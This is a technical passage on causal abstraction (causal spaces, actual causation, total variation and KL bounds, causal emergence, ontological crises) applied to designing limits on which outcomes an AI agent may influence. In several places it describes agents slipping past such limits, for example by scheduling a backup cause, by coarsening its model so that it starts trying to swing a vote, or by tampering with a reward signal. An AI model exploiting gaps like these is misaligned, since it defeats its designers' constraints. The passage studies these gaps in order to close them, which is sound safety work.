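Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, work out which claims about effects carry over between fine and coarse descriptions. A causal space extends measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, and its definition doesn't require equations or arrows between variables. It consists of the ordinary probabilities, P, and a rule K_S for each set of variables S, which gives the probability of every event after someone forces the variables in S to take chosen values. When no variables are forced, the rule gives the ordinary probabilities.

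One variable can have three kinds of effect on an outcome:

- **No effect:** forcing the variable never changes the outcome's probability, whatever else anyone forces at the same time.
- **Active effect:** forcing the variable alone to some value changes the outcome's probability.
- **Dormant effect:** forcing the variable alone never changes the probability, but forcing it together with other variables can.

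The agent's edit is dormant because the scheduled job restarts the service every night. Intervening on the edit alone changes nothing, but if someone turns the job off, whether the service restarts depends on the edit.

The main results concern a *perfect abstraction*, which is much like a constructive abstraction in which every fine variable belongs to some coarse variable's group. Buchholz and colleagues prove that "no effect" passes from fine to coarse (Lemma 6.7) and that "active effect" passes from coarse to fine (Lemma 6.8). Neither result holds in reverse. Combining them gives the possibilities for a cause and an outcome that each correspond to a whole group of fine variables:

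| Effect in the fine model | Possible effects in the coarse model |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Dormant | None or dormant |
| Active | None, dormant or active |

Coarsening can therefore hide an effect or make it dormant, but it can't create one. It can create false paths, however, which makes path length less reliable. Grouping log size with price, for example, created a false path from the log format to purchases.

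Active effects get lost only because the coarse model doesn't record what they change. In the extreme case, a coarse model has a single state and nothing affects anything. For an outcome that both models describe, the position is better. Let A be a coarse outcome, and let A* be all the fine states that correspond to it. For a fine state ω with coarse description τ(ω), the definition of a perfect abstraction gives

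K_fine(ω, A*) = K_coarse(τ(ω), A)

and P_fine(A*) = P_coarse(A)

The probability after forcing therefore differs from the ordinary probability in one model exactly when it does in the other. So if a designer lists the outcomes and the agent keeps all of them in its coarse model, any active effect on those outcomes in one model is also an active effect in the other.

Dropping variables is riskier for claims of no effect. Buchholz and colleagues give an example in which X influences Y through M and also directly, and the two influences cancel. With N_M and N_Y for random noise, the equations can be written

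M = X + N_M

Y = M − X + N_Y

Substituting the first into the second gives Y = N_M + N_Y, so X makes no difference to Y unless someone holds M fixed. A model with only X and Y correctly shows no effect of X on Y. In the larger model, however, anyone who holds M fixed can lower Y by raising X. Dropping M hides this dormant effect. An agent that has judged an outcome to be out of reach should therefore check again whenever it discovers a variable it can control. Dropping M preserves active effects between the remaining variables, since it doesn't change what happens when someone forces X alone.

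A refinement followed by a coarsening can also be unsound as a whole, even when each step is sound. Buchholz and colleagues show this with an example of the following form. Suppose the delay on a page depends on the load from two machines. The agent first knows about only one of them, then learns about the other, and later merges both into "total load". Controlling only the first machine isn't enough to carry out every intervention on the total, so results about the first machine's load don't automatically apply to the total.

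*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) defines active effects for single events, such as "this text is about politics", without building a coarse model. A designer could likewise define each outcome as an event in the most detailed model available. But the paper's definition compares the outcome's probability when an action is forced with its ordinary probability, which already reflects how often the action happens. In the paper's example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 Swiss francs after an accident. The chance falls to zero if someone makes the traveller buy insurance and rises to 1.5% if someone prevents the purchase. Both interventions have an active effect because both change the ordinary probability.

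If the maintenance agent always sends the edit, the ordinary chance that a customer leaves is already 5%, and forcing the agent to send it doesn't change that chance. By this definition, sending the edit has no active effect on departures, although withholding it would reduce the chance to 2%. A limit based on it would ignore the results of the agent's habits. Comparing the action with a named baseline avoids the problem.

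### Whose rock hit the bottle

Counterfactual dependence misses some outcomes that people would normally blame on an action. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses an example in which two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned down even without fire A, so its destruction doesn't depend on fire A, but many juries would still call fire A the cause. Theories of actual causation try to explain such verdicts.

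In the standard test case, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's didn't.

The simplest model has three yes-or-no variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if at least one of them throws. Nothing in this model distinguishes Suzy from Billy, so no definition of causation that uses only the equations and the actual values can count one throw as a cause and not the other.

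Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, as Halpern gives it, both throws are causes. The definition first requires that the supposed cause and the outcome both happened. One then holds some variables off the causal path at chosen values, which need not be the actual ones. Changing the cause must now change the outcome. When the cause is restored, the outcome must still occur, even if one releases some of the held variables or returns variables on the path to their actual values. A last condition rules out causes with irrelevant parts, so "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" isn't the cause of a fire.

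To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we hold Suzy's throw fixed at "no". The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and stays intact if he doesn't, so his throw counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to Suzy's throw.

The better model adds two variables: whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. We can repeat the test for Billy, again with Suzy not throwing:

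| Billy | Does Billy's rock hit? | Does the bottle shatter? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't throw | no | no |
| Throws | yes | yes |
| Throws, with his hit put back to its actual value | no | no |

In the last row, Billy throws but the bottle survives, so his throw fails the test. Halpern shows that no other choice of variables to hold fixed makes it pass. Suzy's throw passes if we hold Billy's at "no", because her rock then hits and shatters the bottle whichever variables we restore to their actual values.

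The better model is a conservative extension of the simple one. It makes the same predictions about who throws and whether the bottle shatters, and in both models the shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone. The verdict on actual causation changed because the definition allows the new variables to be held fixed or reset, and Lemma 4.3 covers only statements about the old ones.

The same thing can happen with the server. Suppose the agent sends an edit that would restart the service, but the nightly job restarts it first. If the agent's model records only the edit, the job and the restart, the edit counts as an actual cause. Once the agent reads a log of what triggered the restart, the edit no longer counts as one. A limit that includes only outcomes the agent actually causes would then exclude the restart, even though the agent's power over the service hasn't changed.

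Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts depend on the model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". People who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model better represents what happened. That makes sense in a courtroom, but an agent may revise its model several times during a task, and nobody will debate each revision.

### Verdicts that keep switching

Adding still more variables can reverse the verdict again. Halpern's Theorem 6.1 proves that these reversals can continue forever, even if every new model is a conservative extension of the one before. The proof uses abstract variables, but the server example can illustrate the pattern. Suppose the agent makes an edit that sets up a backup database. The main database keeps working all day, and the website stays up.

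1. The first model contains only the edit and the website. The website stays up either way, so the edit is not a cause.
2. The agent adds a variable for whether the main database works. If we hold it at "no", the website stays up only with the edit. The edit is now a cause.
3. The agent adds a variable for whether the backup takes over. If the main database fails, the website stays up only because of this takeover. Putting the takeover back to its actual value, "no", brings the website down. The edit is not a cause.
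4. The agent adds a variable for a network fault that didn't happen, against which the edit would also have protected the website. The edit is a cause again, until the agent adds a variable for that protection.

Adding a new danger to the model makes the edit a cause, and adding a new variable for the protection means it no longer is one. The earlier predictions all stay the same. Under a limit based on actual causation, the website would repeatedly enter and leave the agent's objective, depending on how many faults the agent had considered.

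Halpern finds the theorem disconcerting but doesn't think it matters much in practice, because most new features would be relevant only in highly abnormal circumstances. He uses a refined version of the definition, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Under this version, only situations at least as normal as what actually happened can be used to show that one event caused another.

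A story about a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned originally motivated the refinement. The equations have the same form as in the simple rock-throwing model, so without the refinement the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, although most people disagree. Since poisoning is abnormal, the refined definition excludes situations where the coffee is poisoned, and the antidote is no longer a cause. Similarly, a database failure is less normal than a working database, so the edit doesn't become a cause in the second step above.

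Halpern proves more generally that adding variables can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, provided that any outcome in which a new variable departs from the value its equation gives in the actual circumstances is less normal than what actually happened (Corollary 6.4). Under this condition, adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as in Billy's case, but the event then stays a non-cause however many more variables are added. A combination of several events can go from non-cause to cause and back to non-cause, but not from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

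The assumption is strong, as Halpern admits. It treats a new variable's actual value as the normal one. Suppose the website would have stayed up without the edit, but only because an engineer happened to be working that night. If the agent later adds the engineer to its model, the definition allows us to consider a night without the engineer, because that is *more* normal than the actual night. On such a night, the website would have gone down without the edit, so the edit becomes a cause.

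A limit based on this definition would also need a source for the ranking. If the agent learns what is normal from its own data, the ranking can change along with the model. If the ranking is fixed and meets Halpern's assumption, refinement can remove outcomes of single actions from the objective but can't add any. This is useful if the designer's main worry is that the limit will allow too many outcomes into the objective. Coarsening doesn't give this protection, since an agent whose model no longer records whose rock hit the bottle will again count Billy's throw as a cause.

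### The demand for predictable behaviour

In *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) think researchers have been developing definitions of causation in the wrong way. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds an example where it seems wrong, and a new version follows. They would rather begin with precise requirements for a definition. They have in mind practical cases such as an overdose from an infusion pump, where investigators may want to find possible causes in a small abstract model and then trace them in a detailed one.

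They therefore want a theory of causation to have a well-defined behaviour under abstraction and refinement, and give two examples of what this could mean:

- *Correctness:* every cause in the abstract model corresponds to a cause in the refined model.
- *Completeness:* every cause in the refined model corresponds to a cause in the abstract model.

A theory should also handle nondeterminism, because an abstract model often leaves open which of several things will happen. Its results also shouldn't depend on how the same system is described. Gössler and colleagues illustrate this with a lamp controlled by three switches, each with three positions. One description has the lamp on if any two switches match, and a logically equivalent one has it on if at least one position is unused. When two switches match and the third doesn't, the third switch is a cause under a 2015 version of Halpern's definition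 only if the second description is used, which includes a variable for each unused position.

Together, the examples above violate both requirements for abstraction. The example of Billy's throw violates correctness, because the throw is a cause in the simple model but not in the better one. The backup database example violates completeness, because the edit is a cause in the second model but not in the first.

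In the rock-throwing models, no definition of causation that uses only equations and actual values can meet both requirements and still give the usual verdict in the better model, that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. The simple model treats the two throws identically, so such a definition must count both as causes or neither. Counting both violates correctness because of Billy's throw, and counting neither violates completeness because of Suzy's. One must therefore either give up a requirement or forbid the agent to drop the variables that record whose rock hit.

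Beckers's 2025 account addresses some of the complaints. It starts from the purpose of statements about actual causes, which is to learn and communicate causal models, rather than from a collection of examples. It also allows nondeterministic models, whose equations may give a set of possible values instead of one.

Beckers defines actual causes using simplified models, made by removing arrows from the original. An arrow can be removed only if this leaves no directed path between the two variables it joined. The variable that loses an arrow may then take any value it could have had under some value of the missing input. An event is an actual cause if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in at least one simplified model, meaning that the outcome *might* have been different without the event.

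In the better rock-throwing model, one can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the shattering doesn't depend on it in the full model, and the permitted simplifications remove every path from his throw to the bottle.

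In the simple model, however, we can remove the arrow from Suzy's throw to the bottle. The bottle might then have survived without Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause. Under Beckers's definition too, then, adding the hits to the model changes whether Billy's throw is a cause.

Beckers reports an improvement over an earlier definition of his own. Suppose Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. Under both definitions, Suzy's failure to throw is not a cause of the shattering. Adding a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate makes her failure to throw a cause under the old definition but not under the new one. But this is only one case, and the theorems about simplification compare models with the same variables. They therefore don't establish correctness or completeness when an agent adds, drops or merges variables. The account meets the demand about nondeterminism but not the one about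 abstraction and refinement.

Nondeterminism also affects ordinary dependence. Suppose the agent's coarse model leaves out customers' patience, and lists leaving and staying as possible whether the page is fast or slow. After the edit, 5 customers in 100 leave. According to the coarse model, all 5 *might* have stayed without the edit, but none *certainly* would have. The original model gives the correct number, 3. If the agent drops the variables that determine what would have happened, a limit based on "might" includes too many outcomes and one based on "certainly" too few. A coarse model that keeps the counterfactual probabilities still gives the right proportion, 0.6.

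### Which form of dependence a limit could use

Halpern and Pearl distinguish between looking forward, to whether one variable could change another, and looking back, to whether one event caused another on a particular occasion, which is called actual causation. They remark that many of the subtleties disappear in the forward-looking case. An agent applies a remoteness limit while choosing what to do, so it needs a forward-looking test. Actual causation is better suited to an investigation after something has gone wrong, when people can agree on a model first.

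The choice most robust to a change of model is to include an outcome if its probability under the agent's action differs from its probability under a named baseline. The old and new models must both contain the action, the baseline and the outcome, and must agree about the effects of the two interventions, but they can disagree about causal arrows and about what is normal.

This form can miss effects that balance out. Suppose the edit makes three customers leave who would have stayed, and three others stay who would have left. The overall probability is unchanged, but six people's decisions depended on the edit. A designer who cares about each of them needs counterfactual dependence, which also survives if the models agree at the counterfactual level. But experiments may be unable to settle which counterfactual model is right.

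Either form also misses the agent's part in an outcome that has a backup cause. That may be acceptable if the backup, like the nightly job, has nothing to do with the agent. But an agent could schedule the job itself and then send the edit. Either action is enough to cause the restart, so the restart doesn't depend on either one alone.

Comparing the agent's whole plan with the baseline solves this problem, because without the plan there would be no edit and no job. It also detects dormant effects that the agent activates. For example, withholding the edit makes no difference while someone else's nightly job is running, but a plan that disables the job and withholds the edit prevents the restart.

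As with path length, tiny effects could still bring almost every outcome within such a yes-or-no limit. The designer has to set a minimum size for the difference to exclude more outcomes.

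## Checking effect size

The edit raises the chance that a customer leaves by 0.03 in every model of the server that gives the right probabilities for both interventions, however many arrows the model contains. But a new model may group outcomes together or split them up, and an action can affect a group much more or much less than it affects the group's members.

### Why coarsening can't enlarge a joint effect

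Suppose we take all the outcomes in a model together, leaving out the action itself, and compare their joint probabilities under two interventions. Let P be the probabilities under one intervention and Q the probabilities under the other. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between them for any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

This measure is 0 if the interventions have the same results and 1 if their results never overlap. For a single yes-or-no outcome, it equals the absolute value of the average causal effect, so it is 0.03 for the departing customer.

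An exact coarsening can't increase this distance. A coarse event always has the same probability as the set of fine states it stands for, so switching from one intervention to the other changes both probabilities by the same amount. The fine model also has events that the coarse model can't describe, and one of those may show a larger difference, so

TV(coarse) ≤ TV(fine)

The distance is 1 in the long server model, because the file changes after the edit and not otherwise. It is 0.03 in the short model, where only the departure is left.

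A small joint effect in the fine model guarantees a small one in the coarse model, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose exactly one of two customers always leaves, and the edit determines which. The effect is 1 in a model with a variable for each customer, but zero in a model that records only the number of departures, because the edit doesn't change that number.

With a fixed threshold, exact coarsening can remove a group of outcomes from the objective but can't add a group whose joint effect was too small. Refinement can only add groups. Path length is less predictable because coarsening can move outcomes in either direction.

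The same inequality holds for another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

For the departing customer, with the edit as P and no edit as Q, it is about 0.023 bits. Information theorists call the rule that summarising can't increase it the data-processing inequality. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the rule to bound a learned causal model's error about the last variable in a series by its error about the whole series. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

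TV ≤ √(D/2)

where D uses natural logarithms. The customer's 0.023 bits are 0.016 in those units, so the edit can't change the probability of a departure by more than 0.09. The actual change is 0.03, so the conversion is safe but loose.

### Bits of optimisation over a distance

In 2022, johnswentworth proved a related result about distance within a single model. An agent's actions, M₀, affect a layer of nearby variables, M₁, which affect a further layer, M₂, and so on. The proof uses two probability distributions for the whole system, one with the agent optimising and one for reference. The bits of optimisation applied to a layer are the KL divergence between its two distributions. For example, tilting and shaking a box to confine a marble to 4 of the box's 16 slots applies two bits, because it halves the number of possibilities twice.

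The theorem is that this number can't grow from one layer to the next:

D(M₀) ≥ D(M₁) ≥ D(M₂) ≥ …

The proof calculates the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways. The first adds the nearer layer's divergence to whatever the further layer contributes once the nearer one is known. That contribution is zero, because the further layer depends on the nearer one in the same way in both distributions. The second adds the further layer's divergence to whatever the nearer layer contributes once the further one is known, which can't be negative. The nearer layer's divergence is therefore at least as large as the further layer's.

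The data-processing inequality also applies when a physical process takes the place of the summary τ, so bits of optimisation can't increase from one layer to the next. Suppose the server agent tosses a coin to decide whether to make the edit in the reference case, and always makes it in the optimised case. That is one bit of optimisation on the action, the file, the restart and the page, but only about 0.004 bits on the customer's departure. Within one model, a measure of remoteness based on bits therefore never ranks a later layer as nearer than an earlier one.

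A reviewer of the post pointed out that the result was already in a standard textbook's discussion of the second law of thermodynamics. If an optimiser's only aim is to produce order, the effect should fade with time, just as a tidy room becomes untidy. The reviewer also noticed that some arrows in the post's diagram ran from later layers to earlier ones, and thought the proof might need to exclude them. johnswentworth expected that reordering the layers would do no harm, since a chain with every arrow reversed describes the same probabilities. Another commenter replied that this doesn't work where two arrows meet at one variable.

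The choice of reference distribution was more controversial. One commenter imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. In an hour, the player can apply at most 36 million bits of optimisation, so anything the player can reliably bring about must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. The reply confirmed that this was a correct reading of the theorem. But this bound assumes that the inputs would otherwise be random, and another commenter objected that keys are not pressed at random when the player walks away. If the reference is a player who presses nothing, pressing any key has an infinite divergence, and the theorem sets no limit. johnswentworth agreed that the source of the reference distribution was outside the scope of the work.

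In another example, someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server, where the code starts a superintelligence that reshapes the world. This counts as little optimisation, because the probability that random typing would produce those lines isn't especially small by the standards of the theorem. The reply accepted this, but noted that so few bits would not let the sender choose what the superintelligence aims for. That is a fair defence of bits as a measure of steering, but it helps a remoteness limit less, because an outcome could count as remote in bits even though the action transformed it. The total variation distance in this example would be close to 1.

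The theorem also assumes that the agent can affect the outcome only through its actions, and that nothing else links the two. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) describes a case that tests this. If the first part of an action matches a secret key, the environment copies the rest of the action to the target. Suppose the key is one bit long and the target is a string of 1,000 bits, which stays at all zeros if the key is wrong. In the reference case, the agent acts at random. An agent that guesses the key and then writes a chosen string applies about 500 bits of optimisation to the target, but one that has seen the key applies 1,001. Its actions alone account for only 1,000. The extra bit comes from the key, which affects both the action and whether the copying works. If the first layer includes the key as well as the action, it has 1,001 bits, and the theorem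 holds. An agent that reads a password may therefore have more influence than a calculation based only on its actions would show.

### Many small effects

The guarantee about coarsening applies to the joint effect on all the fine variables, and it fails if a designer checks those variables one at a time. Suppose an agent's message raises each person's chance of supporting a proposal from 50% to 51%, and 10,000 people decide independently.

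| Outcome | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person supports it | 50% | 51% | 0.01 |
| More than half support it | 49.6% | 97.7% | 0.48 |
| All 10,000 decisions, taken jointly | | | 0.68 |

The number of supporters averages 5,000 without the message and 5,100 with it. The standard deviation is 50, so 5,000 is two standard deviations below the new average. A limit of 0.02 would exclude every individual but include the majority. An agent that coarsened its model from people to majorities would therefore start trying to win the vote.

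This doesn't contradict the inequality, because 0.48 is less than the joint effect of 0.68. For independent variables, the bits add up. Each person contributes about 0.0003 bits, so all 10,000 together contribute 2.9. The joint effect stays below 0.01 only if the message raises each person's support by no more than about 0.0125 percentage points.

If the variables aren't independent, even a limit of zero on an agent's effect on each one may not prevent a large combined effect. Suppose two backup servers each fail on half of all nights, but never on the same night. An agent then edits the schedule so that they always fail together. Each server still fails on half of all nights, so checking them one at a time would show no effect. But the chance that both are down on a given night has risen from zero to 50%.

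### Averages, totals and units

Designers might instead measure an effect by a coefficient, the amount by which one quantity changes when another rises by one unit. Coefficients can change even if the abstraction is exact. The example of averages in Rubenstein and colleagues shows how. There are n causes and m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. Raising any one cause by a unit adds a total of a to the effects. The average effect is therefore

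average effect = (1/m) × a × (sum of the causes) + noise = (an/m) × (average cause) + noise

Beckers and Halpern give this coefficient, an/m. The original paper prints it as a/m, which appears to be a slip.

Suppose the causes are the loads on 10 machines and the effects are the delays on 5 pages, with a equal to 1 and all weights equal. One more unit of load on one machine adds 0.2 milliseconds to each page's delay. In a coarse model that uses averages, one more unit of *average* load adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 milliseconds to the average delay. If the model used totals instead, one more unit of total load would add 1 millisecond to the total delay. A limit of "at least 1 millisecond per unit" would therefore exclude the individual page delays in the fine model but include the average or total delay in the coarse models.

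The coefficients differ because they describe interventions of different sizes. Raising the average load by one unit takes ten extra units. If the agent adds one unit to one machine, the average load rises by 0.1 and the average delay by 0.2 milliseconds, which matches the fine model. The limit should therefore apply to the effect of a particular action compared with a particular baseline, not to the coefficient on an arrow.

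The change in a total can be far larger than the change in any of its parts. For example, an edit that delays each of 1,000 pages by 0.01 seconds adds 10 seconds to the total delay. The average delay can't change by more than the largest change in any single delay, so a fixed threshold is safer to use with averages than with totals.

Total variation is the same in seconds and milliseconds, so it avoids the problem with units. But it ignores how big a change is. If a page always loads in one second, an edit that makes it always load in 1.001 seconds has a total variation effect of 1, and so does an edit that makes it always take an hour. A designer who cares about the difference has to state the limit in seconds and specify whether it applies to each page, the average or the total.

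### Ambiguous interventions

So far, a coarse intervention has had a single effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention on a variable ambiguous if setting the variable doesn't settle the underlying causes. They too use total cholesterol as an example, with invented figures for all four combinations:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
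|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting the total to "medium" rather than "low" could lower the chance of heart disease by 0.3 or raise it by 0.4. Spirtes and Scheines consider reporting the whole range, assigning probabilities to the different ways of reaching "medium", or answering "can't tell". They regard a single number with no warning as misleading, and point out that a randomised trial would produce such a number. The trial's results would not show that the number depended on which drug or diet the researchers had used.

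The same coarse variable can have a clear effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the example, both kinds of "medium" give a 0.3 chance of heart disease, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, and the effect on that disease still depends on how someone reaches "medium". An agent therefore has to check, for each outcome in the limit, whether a coarse variable is safe to use.

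This kind of ambiguity is a sign that the transformation is inexact, as Rubenstein and colleagues suggest. It also sets a minimum error. If two versions give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the best single prediction is 0.45, which is off by 0.35 in both cases.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) notes that someone can raise the average of two variables by raising either one, or by raising one a lot and lowering the other. It argues that everyday talk about causes often concerns coarse variables whose effects depend heavily on how they are changed, so it is hard to find even a weak consistency condition that they meet. This seems too pessimistic for a server, where an agent can list its own possible actions and test whether they have the same effects. The argument is more plausible for outcomes like "public confidence", which people can raise in countless ways.

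Looking at cases where the coarse variable already has the chosen value doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns that this can mistake a correlation due to a common cause for an effect, as in the cancer drug example. If total load is high in the evenings, when customers are also impatient, the mistake could bring departures within the limit of an agent that controls only the load.

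Comparing neighbouring levels of a combined treatment has a similar problem. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) calls some of the underlying comparisons "incongruent", and shows that the number of these grows much faster than the number of congruent ones as the separate treatments become more complex. For example, suppose an agent records only how many of ten settings it has switched on. There are 52,920 ways to pair a set of four settings with a set of five, but only 1,260 of these pairs add one setting to the original four. The rest are incongruent, because the agent would also have to switch something off. The paper offers a test for whether researchers have combined the treatments appropriately.

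### Causal emergence

Some researchers argue that coarse causes can be stronger than fine ones. Hoel (2016) calls this *causal emergence* and describes it as a case where a coarse description of a system is more informative than the system's full detail. The measure is *effective information*, which is how much a system's state reveals about what happens next when that state is set at random, with every possible state equally likely.

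Suppose a system has eight states. It moves from any of the first seven to one of those seven at random, and always stays in the eighth once there. Knowing which of the first seven states someone chose doesn't help predict the next state, so the effective information is only a little over half a bit. Merging the first seven states into one gives a coarse model with two states, each of which always leads to itself, and its effective information is one bit.

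This result is consistent with the rule that coarsening can't enlarge an effect. The coarse model has the higher score because its calculation averages over different interventions, not because any pair of interventions has become easier to tell apart. We choose the eighth state one time in eight in the fine calculation, but half the time in the coarse one. If we also choose it half the time in the fine model, and divide the other half equally among the first seven states, the fine model gives one bit too.

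A limit based on effective information would still be unreliable. If the limit were 0.8 bits, the system's next state would be beyond it in the fine model but within it in the coarse one, even though the agent's options and their results are the same in both.

One of the two main criticisms that Eberhardt and Lee make of Hoel's theory in *Causal Emergence* (2022) is that it allows ambiguous interventions. To set a system to a coarse state, Hoel averages over all the fine states within that coarse state, with equal weights. For a thermostat setting, this would give a freak case like the half-frozen room as much weight as an ordinary one. If one version of an intervention kills an animal and another leaves it alive, the average describes an animal that is half dead. Eberhardt and Lee also constructed a three-state system in which maximising effective information merges two states with different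 effects. The total variation distance between those effects is 0.4, so any single prediction for the merged state must be wrong by at least 0.2 for one of them.

Their second criticism is that the result depends on whether one describes a system over two time steps and then looks for the best coarse states, or finds the coarse states first and then follows them for two steps. A good theory should give the same result either way. In one of their examples, the first order keeps all three states separate and the second merges two of them. They found that the order matters in most systems. An agent that coarsened both time and states in its model could therefore get different effect sizes depending on which it coarsened first.

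The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports further objections, including that equal weights have no empirical justification and that researchers rarely know both the fine dynamics and the right way to coarsen them. These objections concern the original theory, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) presents a later version. The objections don't show that coarse descriptions are useless. Eberhardt and Lee themselves would allow merging states with very similar effects, and they suggest coarsening causes and outcomes separately. A rough description of a kick is enough for a goalkeeper who needs to know only whether the ball will go left or right, but not for someone predicting exactly where it will land.

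### How far an approximate model can move an effect

When a coarse model isn't exact, the effect sizes that an agent calculates from it may be too large or too small. Total variation makes it easy to bound the mistake. Suppose that, for every intervention, the coarse model's probabilities are within a distance e of the correct ones, meaning the fine model's probabilities after summarising. Let P and Q be the correct probabilities under two interventions, and let P′ and Q′ be the coarse model's versions. Going from P′ to Q′ directly can't be further than going through P and Q:

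TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P′, P) + TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q) + 2e

Swapping the models in the same argument gives TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P′, Q′) + 2e, so the calculated effect is within 2e of the correct one.

The maximum error doubles because the two predictions can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose e is 0.005. The coarse model might put the chance of a departure at 0.055 with the edit, when it is really 0.05, and at 0.015 without the edit, when it is really 0.02. The calculated effect is then 0.04 instead of 0.03, so a limit of 0.035 would wrongly bring the customer into the objective. With a limit of 0.01, the customer is in the objective on either calculation. In general, an outcome stays on the same side of a limit if its calculated effect differs from the limit by more than 2e.

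This bound covers outcomes that the coarse model describes. Coarsening may also hide effects, so a calculated effect of C shows only that the joint effect in the fine model is at least C − 2e. It could be much larger.

The derivation doesn't work for KL divergence, because the divergences to and from an intermediate distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.74 bits from the first to the second and 0.21 from the second to the third, but 2.33 from the first to the third. Several existing measures of abstraction error use KL divergence, as Méloux and colleagues note. Pinsker's inequality can convert such an error into a bound on total variation, so that the derivation applies. If the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats for every intervention, e is at most 0.01, and the effect is known to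 within 0.02.

Total variation also has an advantage when an agent coarsens its model in several stages. Summarising can't magnify it, so the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each stage. After ten stages with an error of at most 0.001 each, the total error is at most 0.01, and effects are still correct to within 0.02. When errors are measured as distances between states, summarising can magnify an earlier error, and Beckers and colleagues had to include a factor for this.

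But e has to cover every intervention the agent might compare. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) uses a similar measure, the largest total variation distance over ordinary observation and over interventions that set one variable. That would be enough for the edit alone, but not for a plan that both edits the file and disables the nightly job. The paper also proves that, for some systems, someone who knows all the observational probabilities still needs more information to describe the effects of interventions. The amount needed grows with the square of the number of variables, even if the description may be wrong by any fixed amount below 0.25. An agent therefore can't generally establish that e is small by studying its logs.

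An average error isn't enough either. In the earlier example of 100 possible edits, one of which broke the login page, the average error was 0.008. If the agent used that as e, it would conclude that every edit has an effect between 0.014 and 0.046, but the bad edit has an effect of 0.83.

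## When the old world model is replaced

The checks so far rely on a map τ from the fine model to the coarse one. When an agent replaces its model, there may be no such map in either direction. For example, once short-lived programs replace the website's long-running service, the agent's new model has no restart, so an instruction to ignore everything more than two arrows beyond the restart has no meaning. Customers still leave when pages are slow, but the instruction no longer determines whether the agent should ignore that effect.

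A replaced model may also have been wrong. Agents often replace a model because its predictions failed, whereas refining a model adds detail and keeps its correct predictions.

### The ontological crisis

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) illustrates an ontological crisis with an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can't rank its options until it has some way to apply the old goal to the new states.

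Defining the goal entirely by the agent's own inputs avoids the problem, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, has a goal of this kind. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For a remoteness limit, this means the goals that need no translation into the new model are also the most local, and they carry the danger of tampering.

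### Translating between two finite models

De Blanc proposed a method for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each current state to each possible next state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each reading, which depends only on the state. The old and new models must have the same actions and readings.

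The agent then needs a translation map φ, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. If the old goal gives each old state o a value U(o), the value of a new state s is the average

U_new(s) = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × U(o)

The map φ should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match each state to its counterpart. If their structures also differ slightly, φ should be close to such a matching.

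To find such a map, de Blanc fits φ together with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The test resembles the two routes used to check an abstraction. To predict what an action does in the new model, one translates the new state into old terms with φ, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. The prediction should be close to what the new model gives directly. One tests the old model in the same way, and also compares the sensor readings. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

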